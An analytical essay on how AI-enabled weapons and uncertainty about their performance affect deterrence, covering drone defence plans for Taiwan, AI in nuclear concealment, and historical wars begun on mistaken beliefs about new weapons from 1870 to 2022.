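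On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exact discovery dates, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

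Unlike with HAWK, outsiders couldn't check the claim by running code, but they did have indirect evidence. Government agencies had already issued warnings based on the discoveries. The companies also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years out to the first half of 2027. This costs money they can't recover, and a company with nothing to worry about would have less reason to hurry. The earlier date supports the claim that the weaknesses are real, but gives little information about which systems an attacker could break or how quickly.

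Other researchers also learned from the disclosure that there are weaknesses to find, and that they needn't look for the same ones in the newer standards. The companies accepted this risk because they wanted the problem fixed, and they pointed users to standards that already existed. In Green and Long's cases, by contrast, the owner of the capability fears that its rival will fix the problem.

Partial disclosure left room for conflicting interpretations. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The two notices may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the week's conflicting warnings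 unsettled markets. A rival government would also struggle to interpret similar notices about a military system, and would have more reason to suspect that the wording was meant to mislead it.

An intelligence service that found such weaknesses might have kept them secret to read foreign messages. The companies warned that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. If a foreign lab could soon find the same flaws, secrecy would protect the advantage only briefly, while the service's own country kept using the weak cryptography.

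## Deterring an attack with AI-enabled defences

A state that reveals its defences usually hopes never to have to use them. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that a would-be attacker weighs how much it wants its objective, how the defender might respond, how much it would lose from each response, and how likely it is to achieve the objective anyway. Punishment deters mainly by raising the attacker's expected losses, and denial by making it think it is less likely to succeed.

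John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) adds that attackers care how long a victory would take. Governments seldom start a conventional war that they expect to be long and to bring heavy losses, and deterrence tends to fail when an attacker believes it can win quickly. A defence that would eventually collapse can therefore still deter an attacker that expects it to hold out for a long time.

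### The attacker's estimate

Suppose country B's attack on country A's island would succeed with probability 0.2 if A's AI-guided drones work and 0.7 if they don't. B attacks if and only if it thinks its chance of success is better than even. If B thinks the drones will work with probability q, it puts its chance of success at 0.2q + 0.7(1 − q), or 0.7 − 0.5q. This equals 0.5 when q = 0.4, so B holds back only if it thinks the drones are at least 40% likely to work.

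As in the earlier table of outcomes, B's decision depends on how likely it thinks the drones are to work, not on whether they actually do. B attacks at q = 0.3, where it estimates a 55% chance of success, but not at q = 0.5, where it estimates a 45% chance.

Deadlier drones may not help A much. Suppose A improves them so that B's chance of success if they work falls from 0.2 to 0.1. B now holds back if q is at least a third, so it still attacks if it puts q at 0.3. A would do better to strengthen the defences that protect the island if the drones fail. If mines and artillery cut B's chance of success in that case from 0.7 to 0.55, B holds back as long as it thinks the original drones are at least 14% likely to work.

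B needs even odds of success to justify an attack only if failure would hurt it as much as success would help it. If the stakes are different, the confidence B must have in the drones to be deterred also changes.

| Harm to B from failure, compared with its gain from success | Chance of success B needs | B holds back if q is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as large | 33% | 73% |
| Equal | 50% | 40% |
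| One and a half times as large | 60% | 20% |
| Three times as large | 75% | 0% (it never attacks) |

### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

The most prominent real plans of this kind concern Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history by Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who announced the initiative, and Sherman, her speechwriter, traces its urgency to the need to deter China.

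A related idea is the "hellscape". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in 2024 that he would fill the strait with uncrewed systems if China invaded, to make its forces miserable and buy time for other American forces to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, turn this into a plan that Taiwan could carry out by itself:

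- From 80 to 40 kilometres offshore, long-range drones in the air, on the surface and underwater would damage ships and use up their defensive missiles.
- From 40 to 5 kilometres, sea mines would slow the landing craft and steer them into the path of attack drones.
- Over the last 5 kilometres and on the beaches, swarms of short-range drones would attack whatever was left.

Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,000 whom the Allies landed in Normandy on the first day. China's ships would have to cross repeatedly, so the drones would have several chances to attack them.

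Pettyjohn and Campbell want to stop China from landing enough troops to conquer the island. The American version is less ambitious. According to Infobae's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, the drones would not stop an invasion but would increase China's losses while American ships and aircraft were on their way. By Mearsheimer's reasoning, this could still deter China, because it would prevent a quick victory. But Chinese leaders would have to believe both that the drones work and that the Americans would come. If they put the chance of each at 60% and treated them as independent, they would put the chance of facing both at only 36%, which is too low to deter an attack under the figures from the island case.

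The American commitment to Taiwan is uncertain. Infobae reports that during a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump questioned the logic of fighting so far from home, and that he had delayed approval of a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. *Taming the Hegemon*, a study from the US National Defense University, nevertheless finds that China's military expects the United States to intervene and that Xi Jinping appears to agree. The study warns that Chinese civilian leaders could become more optimistic that the United States would stay out.

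### What China can see of the American plans

Replicator missed its target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former defence official said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is secret. The Indo-Pacific commander said in December 2025 that Replicator was "alive", and the work has continued under other names.

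In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal Pentagon memo sets a deadline of October 2027 for the command to reach initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants Congress to authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

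Chinese analysts can read a good deal about how much the Pentagon plans to spend on drones and how many it plans to buy. The Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for drones and related work in fiscal 2027. Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more and has spoken of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Pentagon also names the winners of its drone competitions, and after the September competition it planned to buy about 60,000 drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

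These totals are a poor guide to a war over Taiwan. In 2026 one Pentagon office sent more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East, but over 24,000 were counter-drone defences and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that unless American troops were already on Taiwan, they would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so there would be fewer of them. The Congressional Research Service also questions whether Replicator's systems have the range for the Pacific and can work in its weather.

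China can also see some of the programme's troubles. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) described leadership and organisational problems in the US Navy's work on autonomous systems. But the Pentagon's inspector general has not released any part of the *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), which examined whether the chosen systems meet the Indo-Pacific command's needs. A Chinese planner trying to estimate q therefore has plenty of evidence about budgets and delays but very little about how well the software finds ships under heavy jamming.

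*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, examines how Chinese sources have reacted to US hellscape plans. The defence ministry's spokesman said that Americans who advocate a hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell". The military's main media outlet called the United States a paper tiger and suggested that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived. But many Chinese military experts take the plans seriously and see large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war. Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities find the ideas worrying but probably don't believe the United States has made them work.

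This is useful evidence about the debate in China, but it can't show what Xi's advisers tell him in private. Even if the drones had deterred the Chinese government, it would still have good reason to mock them in public.

### Does doubt itself deter?

Some strategists hope that an attacker will hold back simply because it can't be sure of winning. *Taming the Hegemon* offers some support for this, finding that China's military is less interested in two indirect ways of countering American intervention, including a fait accompli, because neither can guarantee success. If Chinese leaders are equally cautious about an invasion, even a modest belief that the drones would work might deter them.

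The effect of doubt depends on what B would otherwise believe. If B was sure that the drones would fail, doubt lowers its estimate of its own chances and may keep its fleet in port. Doubt has the opposite effect if B was sure that they would work, and may bring the fleet out. Ambiguity therefore helps A when its drones are worse than B feared, and hurts A when they are good and A could have convinced B of this.

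B may also expect very little from an unproven defence, perhaps because B's own jammers did well against imitation drones. Shortages of training and doctrine can give it another reason for doubt. Pettyjohn and Campbell find such shortages in Taiwan's forces, and warn that without training and doctrine, even a large stock of drones won't be an effective defence.

A defence that is still being built can also prompt an attack before it is finished. Suppose A's drones will be ready next year and B thinks they are 60% likely to work. B puts its chance of a successful attack at 70% this year but only 40% next year, when it would hold back. The same belief that would deter B next year therefore gives it a reason to attack now, as in the earlier model of preventive attack. If B thought the drones were only 10% likely to work, it could wait.

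How much this matters for Taiwan depends on timing. *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report (Doshi, Dumbacher et al., 2026), recommends that the United States build up cheap drones and missiles within two years. It argues that the war with Iran has badly depleted American munitions and that replacing them will take years. Xi expects his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though Pettyjohn and Campbell describe that date as an internal benchmark. American and Taiwanese commanders consider an attack unlikely before the end of the decade, according to Infobae. If they are right, the new defences have time to mature, but China also has time to develop countermeasures.

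### Why doubt matters more for nuclear forces

The strongest argument that uncertainty deters attack concerns nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI will combine data from satellites, radar and other sensors well enough to find all of a rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines. A state could then hope to destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a first strike. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side searching for them.

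*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains two of Geist's reasons. First, some of the data may be false. An analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives to decide which reports to ignore, and more reports from the same doubtful sources can't provide one. Second, the analyst has to reconcile each new piece of data with all the others. The computing this requires can grow faster than any state can add computers, so the answer might arrive long after the launchers have moved.

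The hiding state also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can simulate an attack and try countermeasures until one works. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist calls the resulting systems of deception "fog-of-war machines". According to Karadeniz (2025), they combine methods such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

Lin admires the book but notes that its argument about computing applies to the hardest possible cases. Real battlefield problems may be easier, and approximate answers may be good enough. The argument about deception seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how powerful computers become.

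A little doubt can deter a nuclear first strike. Suppose A has 20 mobile launchers and B's AI seems to give it a 99.8% chance of destroying them all. If B thinks there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled its sensors and some launchers would survive, its estimate falls to about 95%. But B needs a 99% chance of success for a strike to be worthwhile if one surviving missile could harm it 99 times as much as success would benefit it. In the island case, where B needs only a 50% chance, it has to think the drones are 40% likely to work before it holds back.

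Geist's argument doesn't clearly favour the defender in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan could use AI to hide its drone launchers from Chinese missiles, and China could use it to hide its landing ships among decoys.

Uncertainty about AI capabilities can also make nuclear states more dangerous. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) accept that fake sensor data and poisoned training data might make an attacker hesitate. But they warn that a state unsure whether its own weapons would survive may plan to launch them on warning of an attack, or let field commanders decide when to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are more confident that they could retaliate. Deterrence is safest when a potential attacker doubts that it can find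 the defender's missiles and the defender is confident that they would stay hidden.

### Autonomy, speed and opacity

Lonergan argues that the features of AI that make a threat more credible can also make it harder to reassure an adversary that it will be safe if it holds back. Drones that choose their own targets can keep fighting after the adversary has jammed their radio links, so it can't count on defeating them that way. But if the defender can't call them back, the adversary may fear that they will attack its fleet even if the fleet has turned around or was only on exercise.

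Speed has a similar drawback. Fast AI-assisted strikes are harder to block, which strengthens a threat of punishment, but they may also leave no time to stop once B gives in. Opacity makes both problems worse, because B can't easily check how well A's system works in combat or whether A could order it to stop. Lonergan offers these as propositions for researchers to test, and leaves open when AI would strengthen deterrence by denial more than deterrence by punishment.

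### How much a defender must reveal

Denial usually requires A to reveal more about how its weapons perform than punishment does. B has to believe that A's drones can beat its jammers, and proof of that may help B improve the jammers. To threaten punishment, A might only have to show that its missiles can reach B's ports. The ports can't move, and B can believe the threat without knowing which one A would hit.

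A threat of punishment can also deter B even if B thinks A is unlikely to carry it out. Suppose B gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 1 from a failed one, and it puts q at 0.3, which gives it a 55% chance of success. The expected value of attacking is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. If A threatens to inflict a further loss of 1 after any attack, B holds back as long as it sees at least a 10% chance that A would follow through.

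However, B may doubt that A would bombard its ports after the island had fallen, since this would invite retaliation and might not win the island back. B has less reason to doubt that A would use drones already in place, because A would be defending territory it still held. Deterrence by denial therefore depends more on proof of capability, and less on proof of resolve, than deterrence by punishment does.

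Threats of cyberattack are an exception, because they rely on weaknesses that A has to keep secret. A plan for denial can also help the attacker before anyone demonstrates a weapon. Easton reports that Chinese experts have already proposed shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines in response to Replicator and the hellscape, although the Pentagon has released few details of either.

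## Wars begun on mistaken beliefs about new weapons

Whether a defence deters an attack depends on what the attacker believes about it, and governments have sometimes been badly wrong about new weapons. Historians can compare what governments believed before past wars with how the weapons performed in them. These comparisons can easily mislead, because almost every defeated government misjudged something, and anyone looking for a misjudged weapon will probably find one.

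A case should therefore pass a test with three parts:

1. Before the fighting, leaders held a belief about a new or untested technology, and a record of it survives.
2. The belief affected their choice to fight or to stand firm.
3. The war showed the belief to be wrong.

The hardest part of identifying these wars is usually showing that the mistaken belief affected the decision to fight, since a government can boast about its weapons and go to war for other reasons. A general's remark to aides is better evidence of what a government believed than a prime minister's speech, because governments have reasons to exaggerate their strength in public.

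### France in 1870

When France declared war on Prussia in July 1870, its infantry carried the Chassepot, one of the best rifles in the world. French troops had tried it against tribesmen in Algeria and, in 1867, against Garibaldi's volunteers at Mentana, near Rome. The French general wired to Paris, "The Chassepot worked wonders." According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the news seemed to assure the French that their infantry would have an advantage over the Prussians.

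France also had a secret machine gun, the mitrailleuse, which could fire 100 rounds a minute and had a range of 1,500 metres. The army had 215 of them in storage but only a few trained crews, and nobody had yet fired one in battle, as Weapons and Warfare notes.

On 14 and 15 July the war minister, Marshal Le Bœuf, repeatedly assured the Imperial Council and the Chamber of Deputies that the army was absolutely ready. The decision for war rested on his confidence and his insistence that France should strike first, according to Weapons and Warfare.

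The French were right about the rifle, which far outranged the Prussian one, and German infantry suffered terribly when they attacked it head-on. But the Prussians had better artillery, which could shell French infantry from beyond rifle range. Prussia and its German allies also had twice as many troops (Wawro, *The Franco-Prussian War*, 2003). By early September they had captured Emperor Napoleon III and a whole French army at Sedan.

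France's better rifle may even have done its army some harm. French commanders took up strong positions with clear fields of fire and waited, so an infantry famous for its bayonet charges became hesitant and defensive. The Germans knew their rifle was worse and trained their men hard in accuracy and fire discipline to make up for it. According to Weapons and Warfare, they were right to expect this to help.

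France therefore meets only part of the test. Le Bœuf's assurances were about the whole army, and the best-documented belief about a new weapon was correct. The mistake was to infer from a good rifle that France would win. Chemins de mémoire's *France’s system of defence is put to the test* blames the defeat on a defence system poorly suited to an enemy that combined technology with numbers.

There is a strong rival explanation for France's decision to go to war in July 1870, which is political. Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 had dismayed the French court, and *Franco-Prussian War 1870-1871* argues that Napoleon III's need for a success to offset it had a fatal influence on the decision. Under that pressure, he might have gone to war even if France had had a worse rifle.

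### Europe in 1914

By 1914, rapid-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made it much easier to defend a position than to take one. Yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Van Evera (1984) calls this the "cult of the offensive" and quotes the German chancellor's prediction of a "brief storm". In France, many officers regarded the defeat of 1870 as an accidental break with a long tradition of success, according to 1914-1918-online. The recent Russo-Japanese War also gave them some evidence that attacks could succeed, since Japanese infantry had taken trenches defended by machine guns, though with terrible losses.

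Van Evera considers the cult of the offensive a principal cause of the First World War. Unlike mutual optimism, this mechanism doesn't require governments to disagree. Suppose two states both believe that whoever attacks first will win with probability 0.65, and that each side will lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. Each then expects 0.55 from attacking first. Together they want 1.1, so no division can satisfy both, and each also has to worry that the other will attack first.

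If the defender actually wins with probability 0.65, attacking first is worth only 0.25 of the prize, so any deal that gave each side more than that would have been safe. A shared mistake about the advantage of attacking first is much more dangerous than shared ignorance about whether the drones worked, which did no harm in the island example.

Those who expected attackers to have the advantage were wrong about the Western Front, Gallipoli and northern Italy, where defenders had the upper hand from 1914 to 1917. They were less wrong about the Eastern Front, where armies had more room to move and, according to an article in War on the Rocks, attacked and manoeuvred a good deal.

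It is harder to show that the belief caused the war. The political scientist Jack Snyder argues that general staffs preferred offensive plans for reasons of their own, and that weak civilian control let them adopt those plans. Scott Sagan emphasises alliances, arguing that France could not relieve pressure on Russia by staying behind its own border, so it needed an offensive plan even if attacking meant heavy losses. If Sagan is right, governments might have planned to attack even with an accurate view of machine guns. (Both essays appear alongside Van Evera's in a collection listed by the Belfer Center.)

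Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) compared the general claim that offensive advantages cause war with the record of European wars, and found the support "decidedly mixed". Two facts favour the claim. The great powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest so difficult, and states that share a border have been much more likely to fight than states that don't.

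### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria started the war of October 1973, but a belief about weapons may have led Israel to stand firm beforehand. In June 1967, Israel had destroyed much of the Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian air forces on the ground and won the war in six days. Its leaders expected aircraft and tanks to bring a similar victory in another war.

When Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, urged the chief of staff, General David Elazar, to reinforce the Golan Heights against Syria, Elazar sent two tank companies. "We'll have 100 tanks against their 800," he told aides. "That ought to be enough." According to The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse*, this confidence rested on the air force, the tank corps and military intelligence, and nobody could imagine all three failing at once.

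The other side's new weapons were Soviet missiles, some of which Israel knew about. *Airpower in 20th Century* recounts that Egypt used a ceasefire in August 1970 to move anti-aircraft missiles towards the Suez Canal. When Benny Peled took command of the Israeli air force in May 1973, Dayan and Elazar asked him how he planned to deal with the missiles.

Egypt relied on ground-based missiles and guns, rather than its own air force, for almost all air defence against Israel near the front, according to Weapons and Warfare. Egyptian infantry carried the Sagger, a guided anti-tank missile with a range of about 3,000 yards, ten times that of the rocket-propelled grenades Israeli crews expected. Weapons and Warfare describes tanks pulling back to what their commanders thought was a safe distance. One platoon commander saw a red light drift past and hit a nearby tank, and had no idea what it was.

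For several days Israel lost its advantages in tanks and aircraft. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that doctrine was as much at fault as intelligence. Israeli tanks advanced without enough artillery to suppress the infantry firing Sagger missiles at them, and aircraft could not operate freely over the anti-aircraft missile batteries. The Sagger was most dangerous to tanks that attacked alone, so part of the mistake was in how Israel used its tanks.

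Israel nevertheless recovered, held the Golan Heights and crossed the canal into Egypt before the ceasefire. Its leaders had been right that they would win on the battlefield but wrong about how long it would take and how many people they would lose, which in the bargaining model is an error about the cost of war. This error mattered because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could achieve his aim without defeating Israel, by taking some ground under the protection of his missiles and making the old stalemate too damaging to continue.

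Bad intelligence about Egypt's intentions is the main rival explanation. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could neutralise the Israeli air force, such as long-range bombers. That assumption was also partly about technology, because Israeli intelligence overlooked the possibility that missiles near the canal would be enough for a limited attack. Of these five wars, the 1973 war seems to pass the test most clearly.

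### Armenia in 2020

Armenian forces had controlled Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan, and seven provinces around it since winning a war there in 1994. Azerbaijan used its oil and gas money to rearm. In 2000 the two countries' defence budgets were about the same size, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million, according to Calcara and Gilli (2022).

Armenian and Azerbaijani forces clashed on the border for several days in July 2020. Armenia claimed to have shot down 13 drones, but Azerbaijan said that it had lost none (TASS's *Baku rejects reports of 13 Azerbaijani drones downed by Armenian forces*). A few days later, an Armenian air-defence officer told reporters that his side had shot down 14, ten of them attack drones (Armenpress' *Remnants of downed Azerbaijani drones displayed in Yerevan, Armenia*). Armenia displayed wreckage and published photographs,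 which showed a handful of mostly small models, according to Janes.

On 23 July Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, told his cabinet that Azerbaijan's "myth" that it could defeat the Armenian army, and so demand concessions, had "simply vanished" (Panorama.am's *PM* (2020)). His conditions for talks, Turan reported, were that Azerbaijan publicly renounce force and that Karabakh's right to self-determination not be open to concessions. Armenia's Security Council called its own assessment of the country's security accurate and of high quality (*Security Council holds meeting chaired by PM Pashinyan*).

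Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September. It had converted old An-2 light aircraft to fly by remote control and sent them ahead as bait. Armenian crews revealed the positions of their radars by switching them on to track the aircraft, and Azerbaijan hit the radars with missiles and exploding drones. Turkish jamming equipment blinded other radars. In the opening phase, Azerbaijani drones destroyed around 60 air-defence systems, according to Calcara and Gilli. Armenia signed a ceasefire after 44 days, having lost most of what it had won in 1994.

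Shooting down a few small drones in the July fighting gave Armenia little evidence of whether its crews could cope with the bait aircraft, jamming and larger drones they faced all at once in September. Many of its air-defence systems were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Some had radars that could not track small targets, and others could detect a drone but could not fire high enough to hit it. Because the systems shared little data, one battery often could not pass a target to another that might have hit it.

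Calcara and Gilli nevertheless argue that skill and organisation explain most of Azerbaijan's success. Azerbaijan used some of the same drones that had done badly elsewhere, such as in Libya, where the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Armenia moved troops in the open, in daylight and without air cover, and lost about a third of its tanks. It also placed its air defences too far forward. When Armenia brought in newer Russian jammers and missiles late in the war, Azerbaijan's drones became less effective.

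Fog kept drones away from the most important battle, in which about 400 Azerbaijani special forces took the city of Shusha in close fighting after a five-day march through forests and ravines. Kofman (2020) considers the war more an evolution than a revolution in warfare, confirming an old lesson about how vulnerable a large ground force with weak air defences is to air power.

Azerbaijan had done little to hide its strength. Reynolds (2021), in *Confidence and Catastrophe*, notes that it paraded its Israeli drones in 2018 and that its president said publicly what they were for. It had also used drones in a four-day war in 2016. Samvel Babayan, a former commander of the Karabakh army, warned afterwards that Armenia could not compete, but the government took three years to begin a half-hearted review. Azerbaijan revealed its drones and Armenia's leaders still did not conclude that they were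 outmatched, which is a problem for the idea that states can prevent wars by revealing their weapons.

Armenia had some reason to be confident. Azerbaijan also had more soldiers and weapons in the first Karabakh war, along with a real air force, and still lost. PONARS Eurasia's *The Time Is Right for Ukraine to Revisit the Lessons* traces Armenia's "war optimism" largely to that victory. Reynolds adds that many Armenians doubted that Azerbaijanis cared enough about Karabakh to fight hard for it, so part of their mistake was underestimating Azerbaijan's resolve.

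Two other explanations compete with misjudged air defences. Svante Cornell, in The National Interest's *How Did Armenia So Badly Miscalculate Its War with Azerbaijan?* (2020), attributes the disaster mainly to political errors, arguing that Armenia took Russian support for granted, provoked Turkey and failed to notice how Azerbaijan had changed. Grigoryan (2024), in *Revolutionary Governments, Recklessness, and War*, blames the government brought to power by the 2018 protests, arguing that revolutions promote inexperienced people who are drawn to risk and dislike compromise.

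Armenia's defence minister replaced "land for peace" with "war for new territories" in March 2019, more than a year before the July 2020 clashes. So the belief that Armenia could defeat Azerbaijan's drones probably strengthened an existing policy.

### Russia in 2022

Russia spent more than a decade modernising its forces before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By 2020 its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, was claiming that 70% of its equipment was new or modernised. Operations in Syria and eastern Ukraine had gone well, and Russia had a growing stock of precision missiles.

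In an article that Low (2022) reposted, Robert Dalsjö and colleagues argue that Russian military leaders had "overdosed" on theories of next-generation warfare. In these theories, subversion, psychological operations and long-range precision strikes would weaken an enemy so much that Russia would need few ground troops. *Russia’s war in Ukraine* likewise lists an exaggerated view of air power and precision weapons among Russia's strategic misperceptions, and adds that Russia had scrapped much of what it needed to mobilise for a long war.

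The invasion went badly from the start. Airborne and light forces tried to seize Kyiv quickly and failed, and Russia seems to have had no good backup plan. Kofman, quoted by Russia Matters, said Russia attacked with too few forces on too many axes, some of them competing with each other.

The opening weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were a poor test of theories about precision weapons. Outside experts had expected Russia to begin with a massive missile strike, cyberattacks and heavy jamming. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia’s Bungled Invasion* points instead to the limited initial use of precision strikes and the lack of preparation for electronic warfare. Theories that the army barely followed can't explain much of its failure, unless leaders were so sure of their advantages that they thought a proper campaign was unnecessary. Dalsjö and colleagues suggest something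 similar. In their account, the Kremlin was so sure a threatening build-up would make Ukraine and the West give in that nobody worked out a proper invasion plan.

The rival explanation is that President Putin misjudged Ukraine's will to fight. The RUSI article describes a common view that his war plans assumed Ukraine would collapse like an artificial state, and that his subordinates were afraid to challenge him. *Armies and Autocrats* notes that he had few confidants and that Shoigu had no military background.

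Russia had made a similar mistake before, without precision missiles. ECFR's *Brass tacks* opens with a Russian general's memoir of the 1994 invasion of Chechnya, which was supposed to be a small special operation but ran into ambushes and became a long war. This makes it harder to blame new technology for Russia's miscalculation in Ukraine in 2022.

Leading Western experts shared Moscow's misplaced confidence in Russia's forces. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* finds that they grossly overestimated Russian capabilities and expected a quick, decisive result. They didn't depend on Putin's subordinates for information, so flattery and fear can't fully explain the mistake. Critics think the experts paid too much attention to numbers and modern equipment.

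Ukraine's leaders faced a different uncertainty, and it made them more cautious. They didn't know whether Russia would invade outright, attack only in the east or try to organise a coup, or how much help the West would send. Mobilising early might have damaged the economy and given Russia a pretext, so they held back, which left them less prepared. The brigade responsible for defending Kyiv was still leaving its barracks on the morning of the invasion.

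### British fear of German bombing in 1938

In September 1938 Germany threatened to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German-speaking population. Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany have it. Many people in Britain believed a war would begin with a "knock-out blow", a massive bombing campaign against their cities.

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military planning, estimated that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and wound 1.2 million. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) reconstructs a similar forecast for a war starting in September 1939. The Home Office's most pessimistic figure was 48 people killed or seriously injured per ton of bombs. At 700 tons a day for 60 days, that comes to about two million casualties.

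The main German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 civilians, or roughly one per ton of bombs, compared with the Home Office's forecast of 24 per ton. The forecasts also overestimated what the German air force could deliver in 1938, when it was operating obsolete twin-engine bombers from Germany, far from the English Channel. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), a member of one German air staff noted that it could inflict only pinpricks on Britain.

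History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* describes fear of bombing as a key influence on appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Germany. A government that expects a war to be more destructive will concede more to avoid it. Memories of the First World War, an overstretched empire and a failure to understand Hitler also encouraged appeasement.

British military advice also favoured delay. On 20 September General Hastings Ismay, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, told the Cabinet in a secret note that time was on Britain's side and that, if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months (The National Archives). States that attack preventively believe the opposite, that waiting will weaken their position.

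The mistaken belief about bombing therefore helped keep the peace in 1938, but Czechoslovakia lost the Sudetenland, and war came eleven months later. Historians disagree about whether Britain gained or lost by waiting. Britain built up its fighters and radar in that time, but Germany also rearmed and gained Czechoslovakia's weapons and factories.

### How much of the error concerned technology

The cases differ widely in how far the mistake was about the weapons themselves. The last column is a rough judgement.

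| Case | Mistake about technology | Mistakes about its use, or about resolve and politics | Share of the error that concerned technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1938 | The casualties each ton of bombs would cause | What the German air force could reach; Hitler's aims | Large |
| Israel, 1973 | The effect of Egypt's missiles on aircraft and tanks | Tanks without enough artillery; Egypt's willingness to attack | Large |
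| Europe, 1914 | The effect of modern firepower on attackers | Offensive plans, partly to help allies | Large, but its effect on the decision is disputed |
| Armenia, 2020 | Whether old air defences could stop drones and jamming | Poor camouflage and training; Azerbaijani resolve; Russian help | Moderate |
| Russia, 2022 | How much precision weapons could replace ground troops | Poor planning; Ukraine's will to fight | Small to moderate |
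| France, 1870 | Overconfidence in the mitrailleuse | Artillery, numbers and organisation; pressure on Napoleon III | Small |

Each of these wars had causes besides a misjudged weapon. In every case where leaders fought or stood firm, they also misjudged how armies would use their weapons, and usually what the enemy wanted or would endure. Better information about the Sagger's range would have saved Israeli tank crews, but might not have persuaded Israel's leaders that Egypt would attack.

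Most of these leaders had evidence for their confidence, but it came from a different kind of fighting. The Chassepot had beaten Garibaldi's volunteers, Israeli aircraft had won in 1967 before Egypt rebuilt its air defences, Armenian crews had shot down some drones in July, and Russia's precision weapons had worked in Syria. British planners in 1938 had little experience to draw on, since no country had yet suffered the kind of bombing campaign they feared, and they assumed the worst. Leaders with a recent success seem more likely to be overconfident about a weapon than leaders with no experience of it, though six cases are too few to establish this.

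### Hindsight and the crises that historians leave out

Pashinyan and Napoleon III may have been less foolish than they look now, because people who know how a war ended tend to think its result was predictable. Reynolds, writing two months after the Karabakh ceasefire, calls Azerbaijan's victory no surprise. But ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) says that few experts had predicted such a clear-cut win, and that the Armenian army had been tactically superior before the war. Wawro writes that the war of 1870 seemed "too close to call" while the armies mobilised.

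A defeat also doesn't prove that the estimate behind it was unreasonable. A government that correctly puts its chance of winning at 70% will still lose three times in ten. Because a single war provides only one result, a historian who wants to show that leaders were overconfident needs either evidence they ignored, such as Babayan's warning in Armenia, or many estimates to compare with the results.

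Studying only crises that ended in war creates a more serious problem. Suppose that in 100 crises, leaders badly misjudge a new weapon 40 times, and four of those crises end in war. In the other 60 they judge it well, and six end in war. A historian who studied only the ten wars would find the mistake in four and might conclude that it caused them. Yet the rate of war was the same, one crisis in ten, whether or not leaders misjudged the weapon.

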